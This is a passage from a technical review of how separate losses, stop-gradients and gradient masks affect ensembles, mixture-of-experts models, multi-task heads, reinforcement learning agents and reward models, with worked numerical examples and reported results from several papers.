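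In their first experiment, they divided about 815,000 parameters among networks in different ways and tested them on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in 10 classes. A single network with 1,024 hidden units misclassified 10.2 percent of the test images. An ensemble of 256 networks with 4 hidden units each misclassified 16.3 percent after independent training, but only 10.3 percent at β = 0.95. Fully end-to-end training did slightly worse than β = 0.95. A network with four hidden units is too small to do the task well alone, so it gains a lot from training as part of a larger system. With the same total number of parameters in fewer, larger networks, the choice of β made almost no difference.

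With much more capable networks the result reversed. Webb and colleagues trained ensembles of DenseNets, a deep design for image recognition, on CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes. These are the percentages of test images that each ensemble got wrong:

| Ensemble | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.9 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 small DenseNets | 25.0 | 23.5 | 25.9 | 29.6 |
| 8 medium DenseNets | 19.9 | 20.0 | 22.4 | 25.7 |
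| 4 large DenseNets | 17.8 | 18.8 | 20.3 | 22.1 |

End-to-end training was the worst of the four settings every time. Independent training was best for the medium and large networks, while the small networks did best with a setting halfway between the two. In a third experiment, with 16 simpler convolutional networks, the best β fell steadily as the networks grew from 70,000 to 1.2 million parameters each, though even the largest did best with an intermediate β.

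When the DenseNets trained end to end, one member usually became accurate while the rest stayed poor, which Webb and colleagues call model dominance. Averaging logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, so one very confident member can rule out a class by itself. Once that member fits the training data, the shared loss is low and the other members receive little gradient. The member that was ahead after three passes through the data always dominated at the end, so developers can spot the problem early.

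After end-to-end training, the ensemble of 256 small networks was accurate only while nearly all its members were present, because each network had learned to correct the others' errors. When trained with β = 0.99, the ensemble was just as accurate with all its members, and it kept that accuracy when more than half of them were missing.

An appendix to the paper helps to explain why one percent of own loss can make so much difference. Near the solution, the blend corrects disagreement between members 1 − β times as strongly as it corrects the error of their average. This correction is absent at β = 1 but a hundredth as strong at β = 0.99, and over a long training run even a weak pull towards the right answer can have a large effect.

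At β = 0, every member passes all three tests: it has its own loss, its update is isolated, and averaging its output with others does not change what it does. Between 0 and 1, it still has its own loss, but the shared loss also changes its parameters. At β = 1, it has neither its own loss nor an isolated update, and it can be almost useless on its own. The result at β = 0.99 suggests that a part without an isolated update can keep much of its ability to work alone, as long as its own loss has some weight.

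### Learner collusion

*Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared the two extremes, independent and end-to-end training, on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The study tested eight network designs in ensembles of 3 to 10 members. Independent training was more accurate in every case, by between 4 and 14 percentage points. For instance, an ensemble of five ResNet-18 networks classified 68.1 percent of the images correctly after independent training and 62.7 percent after end-to-end training.

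These ensembles averaged probabilities instead of logits, so a single member could not rule out a class. Model dominance of that kind therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Jeffares and colleagues proposed a more general one, which they called learner collusion: gradient descent finds a solution in which some members' outputs shift in opposite directions. This increases the measured diversity, but the errors cancel and leave the average unchanged.

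They looked for this pattern in ensembles of small networks that predicted numbers from four tables of data, on chemicals, weather, Facebook posts and abalone. They raised β from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and measured the results on test data:

- Diversity stayed fairly low for most values of β and then rose steeply close to 1, often far above the ensemble's own squared error.
- When they subtracted each member's constant offset from the ensemble's average, about half of the diversity at β = 1 typically disappeared.
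- Removing 20 to 60 percent of the members at random greatly increased the error when β was close to 1, but had little effect at lower values.

This is good evidence that the members offset each other's errors, but weaker evidence that the offsetting makes the ensemble perform badly. Constant offsets that cancel on the training data also cancel on new data, so the half of the diversity that is easiest to attribute to collusion cannot harm the full ensemble's predictions. Any harm must come from offsets that vary between examples and stop cancelling on unfamiliar ones. On the Facebook data, diversity had very little effect on the test error.

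The evidence on generalisation comes from a separate experiment with image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. During training, the gap between training and test loss grew much larger for end-to-end ensembles than for independent ones. This fits the explanation, although Jeffares and colleagues did not isolate the offsets in this experiment. Across their experiments, the problem typically appeared only as β approached 1, and they suggested exploring partial joint training in future work.

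Both papers studied ensembles with fixed, equal weights. More recent work has examined what happens when a router sets the weights and whether diversity is worth pursuing.

### Keeping the diversity gradient away from the experts

In *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?*, Veselý and Jitaru (2026) trained mixtures that averaged the expert weights produced by several routers. They split the shared loss into a weighted individual error term and a diversity term, and used a stop-gradient to control which parameters each term trained. A stop-gradient leaves a term's value unchanged but treats its gradient as zero for chosen parameters.

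In every setting, the experts learned only from the gate-weighted sum of their individual losses, an objective that Jacobs and colleagues proposed in 1991. The settings differed in whether the routers also learned from the experts' diversity.

A router that learns from diversity can weight the experts so that their errors cancel, as it could under a shared loss. Otherwise, it favours whichever expert has the smaller error. Letting the routers learn from diversity therefore trains each expert on its own output and the routers on the experts' combined output.

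The experiments covered four tasks:

- classifying photographs from CIFAR-10;
- recognising house numbers in the SVHN dataset;
- predicting bicycle hire;
- predicting wind and solar energy production.

Veselý and Jitaru deliberately kept all the experts and routers small, with final hidden layers of 4, 8 or 16 units. They drew 100 random configurations and trained each one twice, changing only whether the router had access to the diversity term.

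Letting the routers learn from diversity improved the validation loss on every task except SVHN, by about 5 percent on average. Surprisingly, the main effect was to make the individual experts more accurate. They became more diverse only on the bicycle and SVHN tasks. The experts' loss had the same form in both conditions, so the change must have reached them through the routers' weights, which determine how much each expert learns from each example. The routers also became more diverse on all four tasks, which Veselý and Jitaru could not explain. They caution that the experts and routers trained together, so one cannot attribute the gain to better routing over a fixed set of experts.

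Veselý and Jitaru also varied the number of routers from 0 to 32. Without a router, all the experts had equal weights, and the results were worse on every task. Adding one router improved the loss on SVHN by 20 percent. Additional routers helped on the other three tasks, by up to about 10 percent for bicycle hire, with little gain beyond 16. More routers made the experts more diverse but individually less accurate, which cancelled part of the benefit. They suspect that the way routers distribute examples during training leads to some form of overfitting.

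Other changes to the routers had less consistent effects. Training the routers to disagree made them individually less accurate but more diverse as a group, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Combining their weights with an arithmetic mean beat a geometric mean by about 12 percent on bicycle hire and about 2 percent on CIFAR-10 and energy, with mixed results on SVHN. Veselý and Jitaru judge the gains too modest to justify many extra routers, although they did not measure running time.

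Under the tests, these experts have their own losses. Their updates are also isolated, because they are separate networks and the stop-gradient removes the only term through which one expert's output could change another's parameters. The routers still affect the size of each expert's updates. The study doesn't compare these experts with the same experts trained outside the mixture, so it can't show whether they preserve their behaviour.

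It also has no condition in which the experts learn from diversity. That comparison would have been informative because Webb and colleagues found the largest benefit from a shared loss in very small networks. The 5 percent gain is therefore useful for deciding how to train the routers, but it isn't evidence that training each expert on its own loss is better for the experts.

### Different losses on a shared backbone

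All the experts so far had the same task. Researchers in long-tailed recognition have gone beyond this. In a long-tailed dataset, a few classes have many images and most have only a handful, so a classifier trained the ordinary way does well on the common classes and badly on the rare ones. One remedy is to put several experts on a shared backbone, a set of early layers similar to the trunk in the council's network.

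Wang, Lian and colleagues (2020) introduced RIDE, a multi-expert image classifier, in *Long-Tailed Recognition by Routing Diverse Distribution-Aware Experts*. They first tried a shared loss on the experts' averaged logits, which did no better than a single network of the same size. Giving each expert its own classification loss accounted for much of RIDE's improvement in most of their experiments. They then added a term that rewards differences between the experts' predictions, especially on rare classes. In a second stage of training, a router learned to use additional experts only when an image was ambiguous.

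Each expert in RIDE has its own classification loss, but an added term compares the experts' outputs, so what one expert learns depends partly on the others. Training each expert also changes the backbone they share. All the experts have the same loss functions, so they aren't trained for different tasks. On ImageNet-LT, a long-tailed version of ImageNet, the three experts scored within about half a percentage point of one another on common classes and within one point on rare classes.

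Zhang, Hooi and colleagues (2021) gave each expert a different loss in *Self-Supervised Aggregation of Diverse Experts for Test-Agnostic Long-Tailed Recognition*. Their system, SADE, has one expert for data with the same mix of classes as the training set, one for a balanced mix and one for the reverse mix.

Suppose 90 percent of the training images show dogs and 10 percent show foxes, and a blurred image fits both equally well. The first expert learns with the usual loss and gives dogs a probability of 90 percent. The second expert's loss adds the logarithm of each class's frequency to the expert's scores during training. Because this correction accounts for the imbalance, the expert's own scores don't have to, and without the correction they give each animal 50 percent. The third expert's loss over-corrects, and at one of the strengths that Zhang and colleagues used, this expert gives dogs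 only 10 percent.

The three losses produced clearly different experts. On ImageNet-LT, with a balanced test set, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Classifier | Common classes | Medium | Rare classes | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, usual loss | 68.1 | 41.5 | 14.0 | 48.0 |
| SADE's first expert, usual loss | 68.8 | 43.7 | 17.2 | 49.8 |
| Single network, balanced loss | 64.1 | 48.2 | 33.4 | 52.3 |
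| SADE's second expert, balanced loss | 65.5 | 50.5 | 33.3 | 53.9 |
| SADE's third expert, reverse loss | 43.4 | 48.6 | 53.9 | 47.3 |
| SADE's experts combined equally | 67.0 | 56.7 | 42.6 | 58.8 |

SADE comes closest to Drexler's picture of parts with separate measures of success. Each expert has its own loss, and the other experts' losses don't change its separate layers. All three losses train the shared backbone, so they could conflict there. The results show little sign of serious conflict, as the first two experts did about as well as single networks trained with the same losses, or slightly better. This is indirect evidence that the experts' behaviour was preserved, since they were never trained separately.

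Zhang and colleagues then froze the experts and trained only three mixing weights, using unlabelled test images. They chose the weights that made predictions most consistent between two altered versions of each image, because an expert's predictions tend to be more consistent on the classes it handles best. When the test set had the reverse mix of classes, with the most common class 50 times as frequent as the rarest, the third expert's weight rose to 0.56 and overall accuracy rose from 49.8 to 53.1 percent. On a balanced test set, the weights stayed nearly equal and accuracy did not change.

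### Whether more diverse experts help

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VICAL*, questioned whether the diversity in such systems improves accuracy. They trained three-expert models on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, using losses like SADE's, and varied how much the losses differed. The settings ranged from giving all three experts the same balanced loss to giving them losses that differed even more than the usual, balanced and reverse losses do.

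Experts agreed less when their losses differed more, but accuracy on a balanced test set hardly changed. Across models, the correlation between the experts' agreement and the ensemble's accuracy was only 0.11. In a related test with 20 models per setting, mean accuracy was 49.9 percent both with identical losses and with the most different ones.

Rewarding disagreement directly, as RIDE does, lowered accuracy. Zhu and colleagues added a term that could push each expert either away from the ensemble's average prediction or towards it. Accuracy now rose with agreement, with a correlation of 0.76. Pushing the experts apart harmed the individual experts much more than the ensemble, as expected from the identity, because greater diversity offsets part of the increase in individual error.

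VICAL gives all the experts the same balanced loss and then makes their predictions more consistent. Each expert learns to give similar answers for altered versions of an image, and to match the group's average prediction when it sees a low-resolution version. These additions raised accuracy on long-tailed CIFAR-100 from 55.6 to 59.1 percent. Each expert still has a loss on its own output, but VICAL performs well without keeping the experts independent, since they share their early layers and the group's average prediction is part of each expert's training target.

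The finding that diversity does not help applies to balanced test sets, whereas Zhang and colleagues designed SADE for class mixes that change after training. On ImageNet-LT, VICAL scored 62.9 percent on the balanced test set, against 58.8 for SADE. With the 50-to-1 reverse mix, SADE led by 53.1 percent to 51.3. On long-tailed CIFAR-100, VICAL led even with the reverse mix, by 43.6 percent to 42.4. VICAL also altered its training images more strongly, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the losses. They are compatible with separate objectives having a limited benefit, in that developers can give more weight to the right expert when conditions change.

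### How far this carries over to language models

None of these experiments used a sparse language model, in which a router picks a few experts for each token. The most important difference is that an expert in the middle of such a model passes its output to later layers and has no fixed target, so developers cannot simply train it on its own loss as they can with a member of an ensemble.

One could define an expert's own loss as the final loss when only that expert runs, but the later layers can make diversity negative. Suppose two experts output −1 and 1, a later layer squares its input, and the target is 1. Either expert alone gives the right final answer, so the mean individual error is 0. Their average is 0, which gives an error of 1. Diversity is the mean individual error minus this error, or −1. Jeffares and colleagues extend the identity to any sufficiently smooth loss, but they guarantee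 that diversity is never negative only when the loss curves upwards everywhere as a function of the output, a condition that the layers above an expert can break.

A single expert in a language model is also too small to do the whole task, so in this respect it resembles Webb and colleagues' networks with four hidden units more than their DenseNets. The failures of end-to-end training in ensembles of large networks are therefore a poor reason to expect it to fail in sparse language models. Webb and colleagues left open whether model dominance occurs among the branches of a single network.

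Reliance between experts is more likely to carry over, because it requires only a shared loss and outputs that add together. Sparse routing might limit it, because each expert runs alongside different experts on different tokens, so no single one is always present to cancel its errors. But two experts that the router often picks together could still come to depend on each other. Removing one of them from a trained model and measuring how much performance drops would test this directly.

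## Experiments with separate heads on a shared trunk

An expert in the middle of a language model has no fixed target, but a head does, because its output is the answer to one task. Heads are therefore the easiest parts of a network to give separate losses. In the council's network, training lowers a weighted sum of the two heads' losses:

total loss = *w*₁ × department loss + *w*₂ × urgency loss

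Each head has its own loss, which doesn't depend on the other head's parameters. One task's gradient therefore doesn't affect the other head's update, unless the engineers clip all the gradients together. Both losses train the trunk, whose gradient is the weighted sum of the two tasks' gradients.

Even when only a head's own loss updates its parameters, the other heads' losses can change the input it receives from the trunk. In the first section's example of two parts in a row, the first part multiplied an input of 1 by *a* = 2, and one training step lowered the loss from 1 to about 0.55. We can treat that first part as a trunk and add a second head, which multiplies the trunk's output by 1 and has a target of 6. The second head's output is 2, so its error is −4 and its gradient for *a* is 2 × (−4) × 1 = −8. The first head's gradient for *a* is still 6, so the total is −2 and training raises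 *a* instead of lowering it. The first head's own parameter changes as before, but its loss falls only to about 0.96.

It is harder to test whether a head's behaviour is preserved, because the heads and trunk usually learn together, so there is no earlier version of the head to compare with. Researchers instead compare the joint network with networks of the same size, each trained on a single task.

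### Conflicting gradients

Two gradients on a single shared parameter point in either the same direction or opposite directions, but with more parameters they can also partly conflict. Suppose a trunk with two parameters has gradients (2, 0) for task one and (−1, 1) for task two, which sum to (1, 1). For a very small step against the sum, each task's loss falls in proportion to the dot product of the sum with that task's gradient. This is 2 for task one and −1 + 1 = 0 for task two, so task one improves and task two stays the same to first order, which means ignoring how the gradients change during the step.

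Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting if the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, which makes their dot product negative. In the example the dot product is −2 and the angle is 135 degrees. Their method, PCGrad, removes from each gradient the component that points against the other. Task one's gradient becomes

*g*₁ − (*g*₁·*g*₂ / |*g*₂|²) *g*₂ = (2, 0) + (2/2)(−1, 1) = (1, 1),

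and by the same rule task two's becomes (−1, 1) + (2/4)(2, 0) = (0, 1). The new sum is (1, 2). Its dot products with the original gradients are 2 and 1, so a small step against it improves both tasks, and task one improves as much as before. PCGrad leaves gradients alone when they do not conflict. With more than two tasks, it repeats the projection for each task against all the others in random order.

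Yu and colleagues point out that conflicting gradients do no harm by themselves, because their sum is still the gradient of the total loss. A small step against the sum also lowers the total loss the most per unit of distance. If the sum is (1, 1), such a step lowers the loss by 1.41 per unit, compared with 1.34 for a step against (1, 2). They expected harm only when three conditions occur together: the gradients conflict, one is much longer than the other, and the loss curves sharply along the step. The longer gradient then dominates the sum, and because of the curvature, its task improves less than the gradient predicts while the other task worsens more.

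They proved that under these conditions, and with a large enough step, one PCGrad update leaves the total loss at least as low as an ordinary update would. The more similar the gradients are in length, the stronger the conflict has to be. The cosine of the angle must be no higher than

−2|*g*₁||*g*₂| / (|*g*₁|² + |*g*₂|²).

In the example, the cosine is −0.71, which is above this threshold of −0.94, so the theorem does not apply. If task two's gradient were a tenth as long, the threshold would be −0.14 and the example would meet this condition.

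PCGrad can also get stuck when two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. If they are (2, 0) and (−1, 0), for example, the projection reduces both to zero and training stops, although a step against their sum would still lower the total loss. For convex (bowl-shaped) losses and small enough steps, PCGrad reaches either the lowest total loss or a point where the gradients are exactly opposed. Yu and colleagues thought the second outcome unlikely in practice, because gradients computed on small random batches are rarely exactly opposed. They reported large gains over earlier methods, including an absolute improvement of more than 30 percent in multi-task reinforcement learning.

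### Whether removing conflict helps

The projected sum in the example, (1, 2), equals 1.5 times task one's gradient plus 2 times task two's. So for two conflicting tasks, PCGrad effectively reweights the losses at every step. Fixed weights might work just as well. Training on a fixed weighted sum of the losses, called scalarisation, takes much less compute and memory, because PCGrad needs a separate backward pass for each task and has to store all the gradients.

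In *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023) took an earlier finding, that a plain average of the losses matched specialised multi-task methods, and tested it on larger problems. One was CelebA, a set of face photographs labelled with 40 attributes, which they divided into eight tasks, each with its own output layer on a shared trunk. Average accuracy was 91.23 percent with equal weights, 91.18 with PCGrad, and 91.28 with weights tuned by an automatic search. Two other gradient methods reached 91.27. Royer and colleagues doubted that CelebA can separate the methods when the differences are this small, but the result does show that removing conflict between gradients gained nothing there.

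The gap was wider on DomainNet, where a network classifies the same kinds of objects in six styles, such as photographs, paintings and sketches. A small network scored 48.0 percent with tuned weights, 46.8 with equal weights and 42.8 with PCGrad. But all the styles shared one head, and PCGrad's designers intended it for different tasks, so the comparison is less relevant to separate heads.

Royer and colleagues also counted how often gradients conflicted during training. Very frequent conflict usually went with a poor model, for example early in training. Below that level, the amount of conflict was not related to performance, and it often increased towards the end of training while the loss kept falling. One reason to expect this increase is that the weighted gradients add up to zero at the lowest total loss, which is the best available compromise between the tasks. With two tasks, the gradients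 at that point are exactly opposed unless both are zero.

Model size affected interference but had little effect on how often tasks conflicted. Larger networks generally gained more from joint training, relative to single-task networks of the same size. The learning rate had a much larger effect on the frequency of conflict than size did. Conflict still gave some indication of which tasks fit together, since quick line drawings, one of the six DomainNet styles, stood out both in their conflicts with other styles and in their results from joint training.

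The effect of joint training varied by task. On Taskonomy, a dataset with several kinds of label for each image, Royer and colleagues compared joint networks with single-task ones. Several joint networks were better at predicting depth, but none was better at dividing the image into labelled regions. But one joint network needed only about half as many parameters as two separate ones. Where joint training helped, it generally improved results on new images and not on the training data, which suggests that the second task limits overfitting. Royer and colleagues cite a similar explanation for methods like PCGrad, whose benefits other researchers could often match by stopping training early.

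In theory, scalarisation can miss some compromises between tasks, because no fixed weights make them the best solution. Suppose training could produce three networks, with losses on two tasks of (0, 4), (4, 0) and (2.5, 2.5). If the weights are *w* and 1 − *w*, the weighted losses are 4(1 − *w*), 4*w* and 2.5. One of the first two is always 2 or less, so the balanced network never has the lowest weighted loss, even if its developers would prefer it. Royer and colleagues found no such problem in their experiments, but they could not rule it out in general.

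### Policy and value heads

Some reinforcement learning agents have two heads with very different losses. The policy head chooses the agent's actions. The value head predicts how much reward is still to come, and the training algorithm uses this prediction to calculate whether an action turned out better than expected. When the two heads share a trunk, developers have to choose weights for their losses and normally train both heads on the same data the same number of times.

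Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Phasic Policy Gradient*, tried to keep the benefits of sharing without the interference. Their method, PPG, uses two networks and alternates between two phases:

- In the policy phase, the policy network learns only from the policy loss, and the value network learns only from the value loss.
- After 32 policy updates, an auxiliary phase trains the policy network to predict values through an extra head. The purpose is to improve the features in its trunk, and a penalty discourages any change in the actions it chooses.

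PPG needed less experience to learn than a carefully tuned PPO with a shared trunk in nearly all 16 games of Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically. Sharing features between the policy and the value function was critical in Procgen, so fully separate networks were not a good alternative. However, very frequent auxiliary phases made the results worse. The value loss evidently helped the trunk learn useful features but also interfered with the policy.

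The two heads also needed different amounts of training. PPO did best with three passes over each batch of experience, whereas a single pass was nearly the best for PPG's policy. Cobbe and colleagues concluded that PPO's extra passes had mainly helped its value function.

A version of PPG with only one network did almost as well. A stop-gradient kept the value loss from changing the shared trunk during the policy phase, and the value loss trained the whole network during the auxiliary phase. Separate parameters were mostly unnecessary, as long as developers controlled when the value loss could change the trunk. Gradient masks let developers make a similar choice for each training example.

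Two tasks can interfere through a shared trunk even if their gradients do not oppose each other on average. *DNA* (Aitchison and Sweetser, 2022) showed this with a toy problem in which networks learned to predict sin(5*x*) and cos(5*x*) from noisy examples. Aitchison and Sweetser kept the standard deviation of the noise at 1 for the cosine and varied it from 0.1 to 100 for the sine. They compared a network that had a shared trunk and two heads with a pair of separate networks that had the same total number of parameters.

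When the sine had little noise, the tasks did not interfere. As the sine became noisier, the joint network eventually got worse at predicting the cosine, while the separate networks did not. The gradient from the noisy sine has a random error at each step, so it keeps disturbing the features that the cosine head uses. The effect did not appear in shallower networks.

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the noisy task. Aitchison and Sweetser estimated the ratio of noise to true gradient on three Atari games and found 220.5 for the policy and 17.5 for the value function, a difference of 12.6 times. Their method, DNA (dual network architecture), therefore trains two networks with different batch sizes and different ways of estimating future reward. It then trains the policy network to reproduce the value network's predictions, a process called distillation, with a penalty on changes to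 the policy. They removed parts of the method one at a time and measured a combined score on five other Atari games:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full DNA | 252 |
| Without distillation | 226 |
| With one batch size for all losses | 195 |
| With one way of estimating future reward | 191 |
| Basic PPO with a single network | 81 |

The last row removes every new feature at once, so the drop to 81 does not measure the effect of separate networks alone. A fairer test on all 57 Atari games compared DNA with a tuned PPO that had about as many parameters. The median score relative to human players was 207 for DNA and 155 for PPO, although these were single runs.

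On Procgen, Aitchison and Sweetser report average normalised scores of 0.75 for PPG, 0.65 for DNA and 0.49 for their PPO. Cobbe and colleagues' PPO scored 0.58 and is the better baseline for PPG. PPG and DNA both reduce interference while keeping shared learning. DNA does so by passing what the value network has learned to the policy.

### Diluted gradients

Training on many tasks can be slow even if none of their gradients conflict. Suppose 20 tasks have gradients of equal length, all at right angles to one another, and training follows their average. No task makes another worse, but each task's loss falls a twentieth as fast as it would if the trunk were trained on that task alone with the same learning rate. The cosine between each gradient and the average is 1/√20, or about 0.22.

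Loussouarn, Nayak and Leung (2026), in *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?*, call this gradient dilution. They studied tasks that go through a known sequence of phases, such as moving high-altitude communication platforms as the areas with the most users change. They compared a single policy that knows the current phase, a policy with a shared trunk and a head for each phase, and a separate policy for each phase. With 20 phases of 500 steps each, the average rewards per step were:

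| Total training steps | Single policy | Shared trunk, separate heads | Separate policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 26.2 | 33.5 | 43.3 |
| 10 million | 31.2 | 35.4 | 46.4 |
| 20 million | 30.1 | 37.4 | 46.7 |

Each separate policy got only a twentieth of the total training steps. In a comparison with its own baseline, PCGrad raised the single policy's reward from 25.5 to 28.9, closing only a small part of the gap. The paper does not report results for PCGrad with separate heads, where it might have helped more or less.

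Measurements of the single policy's gradients help to explain the small gain. Between 44 and 60 percent of the pairs of phases had conflicting gradients, but these conflicts were weak, and the other pairs largely offset them. The combined update went against the gradient of at most 2 percent of phases. As the number of phases rose from 2 to 20, the average cosine between a phase's gradient and the combined gradient fell from 0.675 to 0.195, slightly below the 0.71 and 0.22 that gradients at right angles would have given. This is direct evidence against conflict as the main problem, though only at the points in training where Loussouarn and colleagues measured the gradients.

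Dilution probably isn't the whole explanation either. If it only slowed learning, more training should have closed the gap, but the single policy after 20 million steps was still far behind the separate policies after 5 million. Widening the network lowered the reward. Using four layers raised it slightly, but eight layers did worse than the original network. Training one network to imitate the finished separate policies gave a reward of only 13.0, or 27.7 with a larger network and more training. One policy can in principle represent any set of separate policies, since it receives the phase as input, so Loussouarn and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of learning all the behaviours in one finite network.

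A single policy sometimes did better than separate ones. When each phase lasted only 100 steps, the single policy earned 31.8 and the separate policies earned 20.9. In another environment, where the agent had to hold a pendulum at a different angle in each phase, the single policy did best when the angles were identical or similar. In those cases, separate policies had to learn nearly the same task several times, each from a fraction of the data.

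A small grid world shows a further drawback of separate policies. In the first phase, the agent could reach a goal worth 1 that left it trapped behind a wall in the next phase, or a goal worth 0.9 that kept the way open. Because the separate policies learned only from the reward in their own phases, they chose the larger reward in 90 percent of episodes and then failed the second phase. The single policy and the policy with separate heads were trained on whole episodes and almost always chose the safer goal.

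### Reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness

Developers who want a language model to be both helpful and harmless face a similar choice. They often train a reward model, a network that scores answers according to human preferences, and use its scores to train the language model. Usually, a single score has to cover both aims.

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models to see what this does. They started from six language models and trained each on comparisons about helpfulness, on comparisons about harmlessness, or on both, with three random seeds for each case. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the human preference:

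−log σ(score of the preferred answer − score of the other answer)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. The mixed models had one head and learned from the combined data, so helpfulness and harmlessness shared all the parameters, including the head. These are average accuracies on some of the tests, in percent:

| Test | Harmlessness only | Helpfulness only | Both |
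|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing dangerous requests | 95.8 | 0.2 | 41.6 |
| XSTest, requests the model should refuse | 98.7 | 11.5 | 86.1 |
| XSTest, requests the model should answer | 5.8 | 91.4 | 63.9 |
| AlpacaEval, difficult pairs | 15.9 | 95.6 | 94.2 |
| One LLMBar test, with misleadingly good answers | 74.3 | 23.5 | 21.4 |

The mixed models often did worse than the better specialist, which Tanwar and Atanasova take as evidence of interference. They also measured retention. Of the test items that at least one specialist got right, the mixed models also got right an average of 57 percent on helpfulness tests and 62 percent on harmlessness tests.

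Retention is a demanding measure because the two specialists often favor opposite responses. If one always favors refusals and the other always favors answers, then on every item one of them is right, and a single model can match both only by being right every time. On XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, the specialists averaged 52 and 51 percent over the two parts, and the mixed models averaged 75 percent. The mixed models were somewhat less accurate on each part than the better specialist for that part, but they distinguished the two kinds of request much better than either specialist. The results on dangerous requests and misleading answers are clearer signs that mixed training reduced accuracy.

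To look for a cause inside the models, Tanwar and Atanasova selected the neurons with the highest average activation in each specialist. About half of the neurons selected in each specialist were also selected in the other, compared with the 30 percent expected by chance. Switching off these shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons specific to one aim lowered accuracy by about a point at most. The shared group was also larger, but probably not by enough to explain the difference.

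They then copied the shared neurons' activations from each specialist into the mixed models. On harmlessness tests, the two specialists' activations usually changed accuracy in opposite directions, with an agreement score of −0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.375 for randomly chosen neurons. On helpfulness tests the score was −0.04, so there was no clear pattern. The evidence that the two aims compete for the same neurons is therefore reasonably good from the harmlessness tests but weak from the helpfulness tests.

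Two heads would give each aim its own loss, but the aims seem to compete in the layers below the heads, which both losses would still train. Developers could separate the aims further by training an adapter for each reward. They could also combine policies instead of rewards, by training a separate language model on each reward and mixing the models' outputs. Each loss would then update only its own model. The mixture might still struggle with cases like those in XSTest, since its answer would depend on how much probability each model assigned to its own answer.

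Rewarding only one part of a model's text can also change another, unrewarded part. Using two models to write the two parts reduces this effect.

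## Experiments that restrict which parameters each example can change

Every task trains the shared trunk, even when the tasks have separate heads. Developers can instead use a gradient mask to train different parts of one network on different examples.

### Gradient routing

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a general method for restricting which parameters each example can change. Developers sort the training examples into groups, for instance by topic, and give each group a mask. The whole network still runs on every example, and the loss still measures its output. During backpropagation, the mask multiplies the gradient by 1 where the example may change the network and by 0 where it may not. Values in between weaken the update, and negative values reverse it. The optimiser then uses the resulting gradients to update the parameters.

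Suppose a network has two parts. Part A multiplies the first number of the input by *a*, part B multiplies the second by *b*, and the network adds the results. The first example has the input (1, 1) and the target 4, and can change only *a*. The second example has the input (1, 2) and the target 7, and can change only *b*. Both parameters start at 1, and the loss is half the squared error.

On the first example the output is 2, so the error and the gradient for each parameter are all −2. The mask keeps the gradient for *a* and discards the one for *b*. On the second example the output is 3 and the error is −4, which gives gradients of −4 for *a* and −8 for *b*, and the mask keeps only the gradient for *b*. Many small steps like these lead to *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, where both outputs are correct.

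If the two parts were trained separately, part A would start with an error of −3 on the first example instead of −2, and would end at *a* = 4. Part B would end at *b* = 3.5 on the second example. Joined together, they would output 7.5 on the first example instead of 4. Masked training avoids this because each error includes the other part's contribution. But if we remove part B from the masked network, part A outputs 1 on the first example, even though that is the only example that changed it. This happens because the mask controls only which examples change a part, and the error still depends on every part that runs.

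Under the tests, masking largely isolates a part's updates by keeping the other group's examples from changing it. Masking does not give the part its own loss, because the loss still measures the whole network's output.

Researchers usually find out where a masked network has stored what it learned by switching a part off, or by training a new component to read from one part alone. Cloud and colleagues did the latter with a network that compressed pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and rebuilt the pictures from them. The digits 0 to 4 could train only the first half of this code, and the digits 5 to 9 only the second. A new decoder with access only to the second half could rebuild the digits 5 to 9, but it produced nearly the same image for all the digits from 0 to 4. This is a clear separation, since a code learned from one set of digits normally works well for the other set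 too. The loss also penalised large numbers in the code, which encouraged the halves to specialise.

Cloud and colleagues also found that masking a few examples can affect where a network learns related things. In a language model with 303 million parameters, they let the word "California" train only one dimension of the activations in the middle layers. Afterwards, the words most closely aligned with that dimension included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which the mask had not covered. They call this effect absorption. Once labelled examples have made part of a network specialise, similar unlabelled examples also tend to train that part. If absorption is reliable, developers do not have to label every relevant example.

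### Tolerance of wrong labels

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested this with a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking. Cloud and colleagues had blocked the gradient as it passed through the activations, which also changes the gradients for the layers below. Shilov and colleagues calculate the full gradient first and then set it to zero for the parameters that an example may not change. They reserve a small share of every layer for one topic and treat three kinds of example differently:

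| Examples | What runs | What learns |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the topic | Whole network | Reserved part only |
| Labelled as other material | Everything except the reserved part | Everything except the reserved part |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | Whole network |

In the example with two parts, the second row corresponds to switching part B off whenever the first example runs. Part A then ends at *a* = 4 and gives the right answer by itself. Part B ends at *b* = 1.5, which gives the right answer on the second example. With both parts on, the first example gives 5.5 instead of 4, because training part A by itself does not prepare it to work alongside part B. The unlabelled examples give it practice at working with part B. Under the tests, the second kind of example gives the rest of the network a loss of its own, since the reserved part contributes nothing to the output.

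The first experiment used children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the topic. The largest model had 64 million parameters and reserved one of its 32 attention heads (components that combine information from different words) and 64 of 2,048 hidden units in each layer for Spanish. Shilov and colleagues left some of the Spanish unlabelled, so that this text could train the whole network. After training, they removed the reserved part and measured how much Spanish the rest of the network had learned.

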